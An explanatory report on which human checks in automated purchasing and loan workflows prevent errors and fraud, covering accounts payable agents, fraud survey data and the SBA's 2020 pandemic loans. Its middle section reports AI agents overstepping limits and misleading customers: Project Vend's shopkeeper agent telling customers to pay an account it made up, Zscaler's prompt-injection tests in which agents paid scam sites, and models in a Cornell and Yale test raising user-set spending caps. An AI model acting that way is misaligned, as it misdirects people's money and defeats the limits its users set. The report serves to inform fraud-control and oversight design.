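# Which human checks in automated workflows prevent errors and fraud

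## What human checks do and how to measure their value

Most organisations that handle money, goods or software require a person to check some of the work. For example, a clerk compares a bill with the order before the company pays it, and a second bank employee approves a large transfer. A checkpoint is a step in a workflow where a person must look at, confirm or sign the work before it continues, or where a person reviews it soon after.

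Companies and governments are handing many of these steps to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as placing an order or changing a server. Accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills, has gone further than most. The research firm Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* describes reading invoices into the system as already a "lights‑out process" at many organisations. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BILL, Visa and Billtrust have launched a pilot in which agents start and complete the payment of approved invoices. Some of the human steps removed this way were stopping errors and fraud while others stopped almost nothing, and a company that counts only the hours saved cannot tell which it has removed.

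### One invoice from order to payment

In a hypothetical routine purchase, a factory needs a new $8,000 pump. A maintenance supervisor asks for it and a manager approves the spending. A buyer picks a supplier and issues a purchase order, which sets the item and the price. The supplier is new, so someone creates a vendor record with its address and bank account. Two weeks later, a warehouse clerk opens the crate, checks the pump and signs a receiving report.

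Then the invoice arrives by email. An accounts payable clerk types it in and compares it with the order and the receiving report. The price is $300 too high, so the clerk writes to the buyer, who resolves the difference with the supplier. A manager approves the corrected invoice, a treasury employee releases the money, and at the end of the month an accountant compares the bank statement with the books.

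Agents can take over most of the middle steps in this example. According to Forrester, they now read invoices from emails and supplier portals, detect duplicates and match invoices even to partial deliveries. When something does not fit, they propose a fix based on how people resolved earlier cases, and pass on only the ambiguous ones. This removes the clerk's typing and comparing and most of the correspondence about the $300, but someone still has to open the crate to check what arrived.

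Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* describes an invoice-processing system that the consultancy sold to a consumer products company. The system processed 92% of invoices without human interaction, with a target of nearly 99%, and the company halved its invoice-processing staff. Deloitte also writes that people review and verify the system's recommendations, but doesn't explain how that fits with the 92%. It gives figures for time and staff, but none for wrong or fraudulent payments before or after the system was introduced.

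Other designs keep more human checks. Microsoft says its Payables Agent drafts invoices for a person to approve and must get human approval before it creates a vendor or assigns a cost to an unusual account.

### The standard controls

Auditors have names for the controls along this route. Many of them appear in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, publishes the book, and federal agencies must follow it.

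**Segregation of duties** means dividing a transaction among people so that no one person can start, approve and conceal it. GAO says different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. At the factory, whoever creates vendor records should not also release payments, because that person could invent a supplier and pay it. GAO concedes that employees who collude can get around this control.

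An AI agent can undo this division of duties without anyone deciding to. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from a payments trade outlet, warns that an AI able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines previously separate duties under one identity. A fraudster then needs to fool only that agent.

**The two-person rule** requires two people to approve an action. Banks call it maker-checker. Two people who read the same screen tend to make the same mistake, so the second approval adds most when it is an independent check. In an independent check, the second person works from different evidence or has not seen the first person's answer.

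**Three-way matching** compares the purchase order, the invoice and the receiving report before payment. The University of Georgia's *Receiving Job Aid* requires it for goods orders of $2,500 or more and for all services. Smaller goods orders need only a two-way match of order and invoice. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* has the end user sign for deliveries but requires only a two-way match for services, which have no receiving report.

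The receiving report matters because it is the only one of the three documents that comes from someone who saw the pump. An agent may well compare documents more accurately than a clerk. But if warehouse staff click "received" without opening the crate, the agent will approve payment even if the crate is empty, however accurately it compares the documents.

**Change approval** applies the same idea to software and its settings by requiring someone other than the author to approve a change before it takes effect. Suppose the factory's system pays any invoice within 2% of the order price. An employee who can raise that tolerance to 20% unnoticed can let through thousands of overcharges without touching an invoice. GAO therefore wants agencies to control configuration changes and to keep any individual from overriding automated processes.

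Controls also differ in timing. A preventive control, such as the treasury employee's approval, acts before the harm. A detective control finds the harm afterwards, and by the time of the accountant's month-end comparison, the money may have been gone for three weeks. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. It also warns that detective controls depend on how quickly someone corrects the problem.

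GAO holds that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This is clearly true for spotting duplicates, because software can compare a new invoice with every invoice the company has paid, while a clerk remembers only a few.

### What a person adds, and why nobody writes it down

Reviewers deter fraud as well as catch errors. An employee who knows that a colleague will check vendor records may never create a false one, and GAO counts deterrence as a purpose of fraud controls.

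People are also slow, which sometimes helps. If a payment waits until Thursday for a signature, the real supplier has until then to call and say that its bank account has not changed. The people in the chain also know things that aren't in the documents, such as that the loading dock was closed on the day of the supposed delivery. They can also refuse to process a payment. A manager who wants a false invoice paid has to find someone willing to process it, and the person asked may go to the auditors instead.

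Much of this protection comes from incidental checks, where someone doing another task notices the error or fraud. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, vendors cannot send invoices directly to the agent's mailbox, so employees have to forward them. Forwarding email can look like wasted work, but it makes these employees the first to review the invoices and spot possible fraud.

Incidental catches leave little trace. The warehouse clerk's official job is to record stock. When the clerk mentions that a delivery never came, the buyer cancels the order, and the system logs a cancelled order. Nobody logs a prevented fraud, because the system has no field for it and often nobody knows it was fraud.

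The psychologist James Reason explained more generally, in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), that managers get fast and clear feedback on production, while feedback on safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident. His *Human error* (2000) borrowed a phrase for the same problem, calling reliability "a dynamic non-event" because people keep making small adjustments so that nothing happens. A business case for automation therefore shows the hours saved but little about the failures that human checks prevented.

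*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives reasons to doubt that keeping one person on to watch an automated system works. Designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

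Bainbridge adds that people who run a process by hand do notice abnormal readings, but mainly in the variables they look at for the task itself. Automating the task removes this incidental check, and operators' skills also fade. In 1983, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack their skills.

The hardest problem in the paper, an operator having to take over a failing plant within minutes, rarely arises in accounts payable because an invoice can wait a day. The points about attention and skill apply better. A clerk who sees only the 8% of invoices that the agent could not handle no longer sees the ordinary ones, and the clerk learned to recognize strange invoices by seeing ordinary ones.

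### Layers of defence

Companies generally rely on more than one checkpoint. James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but a hazard can get through when holes in many slices briefly line up.

Some holes are active failures, such as a clerk's slip. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that may cause no harm for years until they combine with something else. Removing a checkpoint can be such a decision. If months pass without harm, people may conclude that the checkpoint did nothing.

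The Swiss cheese model is popular partly because it is vague. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. On average, their answers matched Perneger's own interpretation on 15.3 of 23 points, where guessing would give 11.5. Only 27 of the 85 thought that adding a slice would make the system safer, although that is nearly the whole idea of the model. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact scores mean little, but the respondents clearly understood the model differently. Perneger also describes the model as drawing attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. This is a real weakness when applying it to fraud, because fraudsters deliberately look for the holes.

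### Putting a number on a checkpoint

A human checkpoint is load-bearing if removing it would raise losses because no other control stops the same errors or fraud. To test this, compare losses with and without the checkpoint. A reviewer who catches 30 bad invoices a year adds nothing if the next control would have caught the same 30. A checkpoint's value therefore depends on its unique catches, which are the bad items it stops that no later control would have stopped.

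The yearly value of a checkpoint is then

**value = N × p × d × (1 − r) × L**

- N is the number of items that reach the checkpoint.
- p is the share of them that are bad.
- d is the catch rate, the share of the bad items that the checkpoint stops.
- r is the chance that a later control would have stopped a caught item anyway.
- L is the average loss from a bad item that gets through.

From this the company subtracts the cost of the review and the cost of good items that the reviewer wrongly stops.

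In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, of which 100 (0.1%) are bad. Its reviewers catch 30 of them. A later control would have stopped half of those, leaving 15 that only the reviewers would have caught. At $20,000 each, catching those 15 is worth $300,000. Review time costs $2 per invoice, or $200,000 in all, so the check saves a net $100,000 a year.

That $100,000 margin is thin. It disappears if the reviewers also hold up 2% of the good invoices and each delay costs $50 in phone calls and late fees. It also disappears if the catch rate is 20% instead of 30%. Few companies know their catch rate, but they can estimate it by planting known errors in the work.

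Now suppose the company reviews only the 2,000 invoices on which the supplier's bank details have changed, and that these include 60 of the 100 bad invoices. In the last column of the table, the company also phones the supplier on a number already on file, which raises the cost to $20 per invoice and the catch rate to 80%. All the figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of wrongly stopped invoices.

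| | Review every invoice | Review changed bank details only | Changed bank details, with a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices reviewed | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad invoices among them | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Unique catches | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Losses avoided | $300,000 | $180,000 | $480,000 |
| Review cost | $200,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Net value | $100,000 | $176,000 | $440,000 |

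The narrow review gives up six unique catches worth $120,000, but finding those six meant reading 98,000 other invoices at a cost of $196,000. The money saved pays for the phone call many times over. This result depends on bad invoices being concentrated among those the company reviews. If invoices with changed bank details were no riskier than the rest, the 2,000 reviewed would contain two bad ones, and the review without the phone call would barely cover its cost.

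The formula can mislead because r depends on the other controls staying in place. If two checkpoints catch the same 30 bad invoices, neither has any unique catches, so each looks safe to remove. Removing both would cost the company $600,000 a year.

The formula also treats p as fixed, so it leaves out deterrence. Suppose the company ends its review of every invoice, people inside and outside the company notice, and the number of bad invoices rises from 100 to 120. The later control stops half of the extra 20. The remaining 10 cost $200,000, as much as the company was paying for the whole review.

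## Purchasing and invoices: fraud records and AI buyers

Invented figures can illustrate how a checkpoint might pay for itself, but real data are needed to tell whether checkpoints do. The best-known data come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the professional body for fraud investigators. It covers occupational fraud, which people commit against the organisation they work for.

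Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries. The median loss was $104,000, the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and 56% of the victims recovered nothing.

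The ACFE then took 18 controls one at a time. For each, it split the cases into organisations that had the control when the fraud happened and organisations that didn't, and compared the medians. Losses were lower with the control in all 18 comparisons. These four had some of the largest gaps:

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
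|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Management review here means managers checking whether controls, processes, accounts or transactions follow company policy. That is much broader than a manager signing each invoice, so the $84,000 and $186,000 figures don't show that the signature is worth keeping. The 18 controls don't include three-way matching, segregation of duties or phone calls to suppliers.

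### Why the gaps prove less than they seem to

The ACFE did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between the organisations, and well-run organisations tend to have many controls at once. Organisations with a code of conduct had a median loss of $100,000 and those without one $200,000, the same 50% reduction as for surprise audits. A document that employees sign when they join probably doesn't halve fraud losses. More likely, the 12% of victims without a code of conduct also lacked many other controls.

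Company size explains little of the difference in losses. Only 41% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had management review, against 79% of larger ones, but median losses hardly differed by size, ranging from $100,000 to $126,000. The perpetrator's rank matters far more. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. An owner who steals may also have decided that nobody would review the accounts, in which case the owner caused both the missing review and the large loss.

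The survey also covers only detected frauds, so it can't show how many a control prevented. Preventing small frauds can even make a control look bad, because it raises the median loss. Suppose five companies each suffer one fraud, with losses of $10,000, $20,000, $100,000, $300,000 and $900,000. The median loss is $100,000. If a control deters the two smallest frauds, the median rises to $300,000, although total losses fall.

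Data monitoring, in which software or analysts search transactions for suspicious patterns, did about as well as management review on both loss and duration. This evidence is weak for the same reasons, but it supports automating some of the review. Frauds uncovered by automated monitoring had run for a median of seven months, compared with twelve for those revealed by tips.

Data monitoring looks less effective in the figures on how fraud was first detected. In the US and Canadian cases, 49% of victims had data monitoring, but automated monitoring made the first detection in only 4% of cases. Management review existed at 64% of victims and made the first detection in 17%. So where each control existed, monitoring detected the fraud first in roughly one case in twelve, and management review in roughly one in four. Monitoring may also help by deterring fraud or giving auditors leads, which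 these figures don't measure.

Worldwide, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, far more than either. Internal audit came next with 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, and 14% were anonymous. Employee tips alone exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds in the survey, more than any department responsible for detecting fraud.

### Three purchasing frauds and who notices them

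In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay an invoice for something fictitious, inflated or personal. Such schemes made up 21% of the ACFE's cases, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median duration of 14 months. For example, a buyer at the pump factory could register a company that exists only on paper, add it to the vendor records, and invoice the factory $4,000 a month for inspecting machines.

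If the fake company charged for goods, the warehouse clerk could report that nothing had arrived, but nobody signs a receiving report for an inspection. The maintenance supervisor might notice, knowing that no inspector ever came, and so might a clerk who has dealt with every maintenance firm in the area and has never heard of this one. Matching documents doesn't help much when the thief writes them. According to the ACFE, perpetrators created fake physical documents in 39% of cases and fake electronic ones in 28%. However, software can compare every vendor's bank account with employees' salary accounts, a check that few clerks would ever do.

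A kickback is a secret payment from a supplier to the buyer who chose it. For example, a buyer might order an $8,000 pump at $9,500 and receive $700 in cash from the supplier. The pump arrives and works, and the purchase order, invoice and receiving report all agree because the overcharge was in the order from the start. Among the ACFE's cases with a perpetrator in the purchasing department, 83% involved corruption, which includes kickbacks and other conflicts of interest.

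Only someone who knows what pumps cost or who lost the business can expose a kickback, such as a rival supplier that never understood why its lower bid failed. A colleague who covers for the buyer during a vacation may also find out. The stand-in takes the supplier's calls, asks another firm for a quote and gets a price $1,500 lower, and the buyer isn't there to explain the difference away. This is the reason for mandatory vacations. The ACFE lists refusing to take vacations as a warning sign, and the median loss in cases where it occurred was $250,000. Organisations with job rotation or mandatory vacations have low losses, which fits this explanation, but the low losses could equally reflect the kind of organisation that adopts such rules.

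The third fraud, changing a supplier's bank details, usually comes from outside the company. A fraudster poses as a real supplier and asks the company to send future payments to a new account. In a newspaper column, *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, the business consultant Hardy (2026) describes a version in which the supplier and the invoice are genuine and the amount matches the contract. The request to change the account comes from the managing director's email address, uses his usual phrasing, and mentions a real conversation. The company pays because nobody phones to confirm the request.

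This payment passes a three-way match because the order, delivery and amount are all correct. A clerk who knows the supplier's bookkeeper might notice something odd about the email, but a good imitation makes that less likely. The reliable check is to call the supplier on a number the company already had, since calling the number in the email would only reach the fraudster.

The call works as an independent check because its evidence comes from somewhere the fraudster doesn't control. An AI agent could make the call instead of a person, as long as it has to use the number on file and can't replace that number with one from its inbox.

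There are no good figures on how often call-backs succeed or how common the fraud is. The ACFE counts cases in which an employee reroutes a supplier's payment, but only as part of a broader category, which made up 10% of its cases and had a median loss of $114,000. It leaves out frauds by outsiders acting alone. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 750 US finance workers by the software vendor Yooz, in which 70% knew of an attempted payment fraud at their organisation in the previous two years or couldn't rule one out. Hardly anyone can rule one out, so the 70% is little guide to how common these attempts are. A late change of bank account is also a warning sign outside purchasing, for instance among applicants for US pandemic business loans.

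### When the people who notice leave

If employee tips expose nearly a quarter of detected frauds, a company that cuts half its invoice clerks, as Deloitte's client did, also loses many of the people who might have reported fraud. Clerks like these mostly act as incidental checks, as bank tellers sometimes do when a customer makes an odd withdrawal.

Tips from outside the company also depend on staff to recognise them. A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster will eventually call to ask where the money is. A clerk who takes that call may realise what has happened, but an AI agent that handles supplier correspondence may treat it as another late-payment query, send a copy of the payment confirmation and close the case. Companies can fix this fairly cheaply by sending every complaint about a missing payment to a person.

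Training may help make up for the lost witnesses, but the ACFE's comparison doesn't show that it does. The ACFE writes that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to give a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so even if training made no difference, one would expect about 67% of the tips to come from trained employees, which is only slightly less than 71%.

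Having fewer people in the process also leaves fewer who might steal, since an AI agent has no use for a kickback and won't split stolen money with a supplier. Accounting staff committed 13% of the frauds in the survey and purchasing staff 6%. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases, and the median loss rose from $55,000 with one perpetrator to $324,000 with three or more.

However, executives commit the costliest frauds, and automation does less to prevent those. When an AI agent processes invoices, an executive who wants a false one paid no longer needs a willing clerk and may only have to change a rule or add a vendor. Automating accounts payable probably prevents some small thefts by clerks but makes large ones by their bosses harder to notice. The ACFE's survey can't show which effect is bigger, because it included no question about how much of the work was automated.

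Replacing a manager's review with software could also either strengthen or weaken deterrence. An employee who knows that software examines every invoice may fear it more than a manager who glances at a few. But someone who works with the software every day learns what it flags and can keep invoices just below the limit. Surprise audits don't have this weakness because employees can't predict when they will happen or what the auditors will ask for. The ACFE advises companies to tell employees about both data monitoring and surprise audits, because a check can only deter people who know about it.

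### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested an AI buyer in Project Vend. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without disclosing this to the agent.

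The agent was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers. It was much worse at deciding what to pay and charge. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others made similar requests, the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. This caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. The agent also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

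Customers got the agent to issue many discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted, mostly by asking. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A message like that would look the same as bank-details fraud to a customer's accounts payable department, and the call-back would catch both.

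Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and more supervision. The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, and Anthropic required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. The agent still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to go to a human before every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes.

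Anthropic also added an AI supervisor, a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the supervisor approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor. Its explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Approval by a second agent running on the same model is therefore a poor example of an independent check.

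In two incidents, employees noticed legal problems that the agents had missed. One employee proposed that the shop agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Later, after an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague objected. Neither colleague who objected seems to have been responsible for reviewing the agent's contracts, so these checks were incidental and happened because people could see the agent's conversations.

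Project Vend was more a demonstration than an experiment. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and customers also got tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Its customers also tried to fool the shopkeeper for fun, which is unusual for most shops, but suppliers and fraudsters have reasons to try too, with more money at stake.

Andon Labs has since given its agents more freedom. NBC News reports that Luna, the agent running a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, has "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of roughly $100,000. Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and bought the shop's internet service. It also booked the installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday without checking whether the employee who had to be there was free. Fortune (2026) describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, although people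 still do the physical work. Luna also ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The spending cap did not prevent this, but a colleague who asked how many candles a small shop can sell might have.

### Agents that pay the wrong people

Fraudsters have started to target AI purchasing agents directly. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described scam websites built to mislead both AI agents and human software developers, including one that asked for $3 for a worthless software licence. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test of an agent that researchers built to browse the web and make payments without a spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested, though no real money was used.

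Zscaler does not report that any agent outside the test lost money. The scammers' cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts this scam asked for, so they may have come from earlier frauds. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-written summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents, says the scams led to financial losses, but Zscaler's findings don't support this.

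In another test, Zscaler asked models to judge a fake copy of a cryptocurrency website. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, no model accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the fake in one version of the test, and a different model did in another. A trustworthy reference from a separate source helped the models, just as a phone number on file helps a clerk making a call-back.

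A spending limit has to be set somewhere the AI agent cannot change it, such as at the bank. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale got around user-set policies and raised the spending cap when they also had access to the user's email.

It is also unclear who would bear the loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose AI agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice that tricks the agent into paying a new bank account. UK banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one in advance by setting up the agent. A second scheme refunds victims who were tricked into paying a fraudster,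 but its rules don't make clear whether they apply when the fraudster tricked software.

### One agent with every permission

According to PYMNTS, the main danger of finance agents is how much authority they have, more than the facts they make up. The bank-details fraud shows why. At the factory, one person reads the supplier's email, another changes the vendor record, a manager approves the next invoice and a treasury employee releases the money. Any of the four might question the new account.

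An agent with access to email, purchasing and payments does all four steps. If it accepts the email, it updates the vendor record. When the invoice comes, the agent compares the account on the invoice with the vendor record, and they match because the agent changed the record itself. The company may still formally have all its controls, and the later steps still run, but they repeat the first mistake.

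Dividing the work among several agents only partly solves this problem. If they all run on the same model, an email that misleads one may well mislead the next, as the example of Project Vend's supervisor suggests. Separate permissions still help, because an agent that reads email but can't edit vendor records can't complete the fraud, even if the email fools it. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose who gets paid. This seems a sensible limit on what an agent may do alone. It can keep paying verified accounts, while a new or changed account waits for a call-back. Such changes are rare compared with invoices, so the call-backs cause little delay overall.

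The case for AI buyers is strongest for purchases that no human was checking. Large companies have thousands of small supplier contracts that no buyer has time to negotiate, so using an AI agent to negotiate them doesn't remove a human check. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate more supplier deals than human teams could handle, and that the contracts are binding.

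The article also describes a study, led from MIT's business school, of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. The overall winner prepared thoroughly before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, which no human buyer would manage. Another strong performer tricked opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A company whose agent reveals the highest price it will pay could lose money on every contract even if all the invoices look correct.

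These are good reasons to expect savings, but PYMNTS gives no figures for savings or errors at the three companies. The 180,000 negotiations took place in a competition. Deloitte's 92% is a more specific deployment figure, but it also comes without an error count.

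## Pandemic business loans approved without a second reviewer

Companies that automate approvals rarely publish error counts, but auditors have examined one large government case in detail. In 2020 the Small Business Administration (SBA), the US agency that lends to businesses after disasters, approved more than three million pandemic loans using a process in which software did most of the checking. *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020), by the agency's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes how the process worked and which loans looked suspicious.

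The loans, called Economic Injury Disaster Loans, normally help a business pay its bills after a hurricane or flood. Before the pandemic, the SBA got applicants' tax records directly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to confirm that a business existed and could repay. It also applied a two-person rule, called the Rule of Two, to each loan.

The SBA usually received about 65,000 applications a year. On March 31, 2020 alone, it received more than 680,000. By July 31 the total had passed 14 million, and the SBA had approved 3.2 million loans worth $169.3 billion. In the previous 67 years it had approved 2.2 million disaster loans worth $66.7 billion. Its application website crashed repeatedly and may have shown some applicants' data to others, so the SBA handed intake and screening to a contractor, which passed the work to a subcontractor with its own software.

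In the same weeks, Congress removed the tax check through the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, which barred the SBA from using tax records for these loans. The law let the agency approve applicants based on their credit score and their own statements about revenue, costs and when the business started. Only businesses that existed by January 31, 2020 were eligible, but the SBA mostly took the applicant's word for the date. When staff did check, they searched the internet for signs of the business, which a fraudster could quickly create by putting up a website.

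### Approval in batches

The subcontractor's software compared each application with public records, looked for signs of fraud and checked the applicant's credit. It then sent the SBA a recommendation to approve or decline, along with any warning flags. Applications without a major problem counted as "clean" and went in batches of 25 to 50 to an SBA team lead, who approved each batch with little or no vetting.

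The definition of "clean" was generous. An invalid bank account or suspected identity fraud disqualified an application. But an application could still count as clean if it came from abroad, if it was one of many sent in quick succession, if the phone number had no link to the business, or if the software couldn't confirm that the business was registered.

Applications that people did read were reviewed quickly. The SBA expected loan officers to make at least four decisions an hour and team leads to make 10 to 12, or one every five or six minutes. Even at that pace, a team lead would have needed more than four hours to read a batch of 50.

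SBA officials said the Rule of Two still applied, with the software as the first reviewer and the team lead as the second. SBA management later argued that this was at least as robust as review by two people, and called it "counterintuitive" that someone reading individual applications could spot trends that an algorithm could not.

SBA OIG rejected this argument. Staff had ignored some of the software's flags, so part of the first review had no effect. The software could also verify bank accounts only about 60% of the time because, by the subcontractor's estimate, 40% of banks did not collect enough customer information. On August 12, the SBA discovered that the software did not always link applications that shared the same details, so it may have missed some duplicates.

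The agency was right that software is better at finding duplicates. One applicant submitted 38 applications, and the software flagged them as possible fraud or duplicates. But different loan officers handled some of them, and the SBA paid at least two, totaling $384,600. An officer who sees one application won't know about the other 37 unless the software's flag reaches the officer and the officer acts on it.

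In other cases, a person reading the applications would probably have noticed something suspicious. Someone applied for 85 loans in the names of jewellery stores, gas stations, psychiatric services and other businesses, using one internet connection and what looked like a fish market's email address. The SBA approved 84 of them and paid $9.4 million. Ten supposed bathroom renovation companies in one city shared the email address of a burrito restaurant and received $1.4 million. SBA OIG classed both groups as potentially fraudulent.

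It was therefore defensible to count the software as a reviewer for the things it could compare, but not to count the team lead, because approving 50 applications without reading them is not a review. In practice, the subcontractor's software was the only reviewer of a clean application.

### Changing the bank account after the check

Applicants could also get around the software by changing their details after it had checked them. Suppose a thief applies in the name of a real bakery and enters the bakery's bank account number. The name and account match, so the application passes. The thief then replaces the account number with that of a prepaid debit card before the SBA pays the loan, and the money goes to an account the software never checked.

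An official at the subcontractor told the inspectors that applicants could change their bank details at any point in the process. By July 31, the SBA had approved 281,414 loans, worth $14.3 billion, for which the bank account on record differed from the one on the application. It had paid out $13.4 billion of this by then.

In one case, 22 applications for farms in six states came from the same internet address with nearly identical financial data. Thirteen of them listed different bank accounts when they came in. Before payment, the accounts changed to ones at three other banks, and the SBA paid them $1.9 million.

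Many of the changes were innocent. Some applicants swapped two digits or typed the bank's routing number into the account field, and SBA staff contacted them to get the right number. Others gave a personal account and later switched to a business one. SBA OIG did not review the 281,414 loans individually, so the $14.3 billion is the value of loans with a warning sign, not a reliable estimate of the amount stolen.

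The SBA replied that many changes had gone through a controlled process. From June 3, it invited more than two million businesses to correct their details after their requests for an advance grant had failed, and it ran the new details through the same checks. These second attempts failed more than 761,000 times, which suggests that the checks were stopping some bad requests. But the agency also agreed to examine a sample of loans whose new account numbers had not gone through its bank validation, implicitly conceding that such loans existed.

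A second human reviewer might not have caught the switch, because the applicant could wait until both reviewers had approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The remedy is to lock the details after the check or repeat the check whenever they change. For the same reason, a company should call a supplier to confirm new bank details, even if it has paid that supplier for years.

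### The corrections of August 2020

On August 10, 2020, the inspectors briefed the head of the SBA, and the agency changed several rules the same day. It cut back on batch approvals and told staff to investigate and resolve every flag before deciding on a loan. Loan officers had to check Social Security and tax numbers by hand on duplicate applications. They also had to decline applications automatically for certain flags, such as a device associated with fraud or an email address with movable full stops. Some email services ignore full stops, so john.smith and jo.hn.smith can reach the same inbox but look like two applicants. In mid-August the subcontractor made the software verify the bank account again whenever an applicant changed it.

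According to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), SBA staff manually reviewed every application before approval after that month. If the missing human review had been the main problem, suspicious loans should have become rarer. The inspectors' own figures don't show this:

| Warning sign | Approved by July 31, 2020 | Approved by September 30, 2020 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared internet address | $62.7 billion | $73.0 billion | Accountants or law firms applying for clients |
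| Shared email address | $26.7 billion | $29.9 billion | Tax preparers applying for clients |
| Shared business address | $15.4 billion | $18.2 billion | Taxi and delivery drivers giving a company's address |
| Changed bank account | $14.3 billion | $16.5 billion | Typing errors, or a switch to a business account |
| Shared bank account | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion | A landlord with several rental properties |

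The groups overlap, so their amounts can't be added up. Loans with changed accounts grew by 15% in these two months, while the SBA's figures imply that the whole programme grew by about 13% up to mid-October, so the share of loans with this warning sign evidently didn't fall. This is only weak evidence against the new rules, because the later figures include the first ten days of August. Changed accounts approved in September should also at least have passed a second verification, so they were probably innocent more often than those approved in June.

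### How much of the money went to fraud

In June 2023, the inspector general estimated potential fraud in this loan programme at $136 billion, about a third of the money it paid out. The estimate rose to more than $200 billion when it included the Paycheck Protection Program, under which banks made forgivable loans that the SBA guaranteed. The same month, the SBA estimated likely fraud at $36 billion across its pandemic programmes, including $28 billion in this one.

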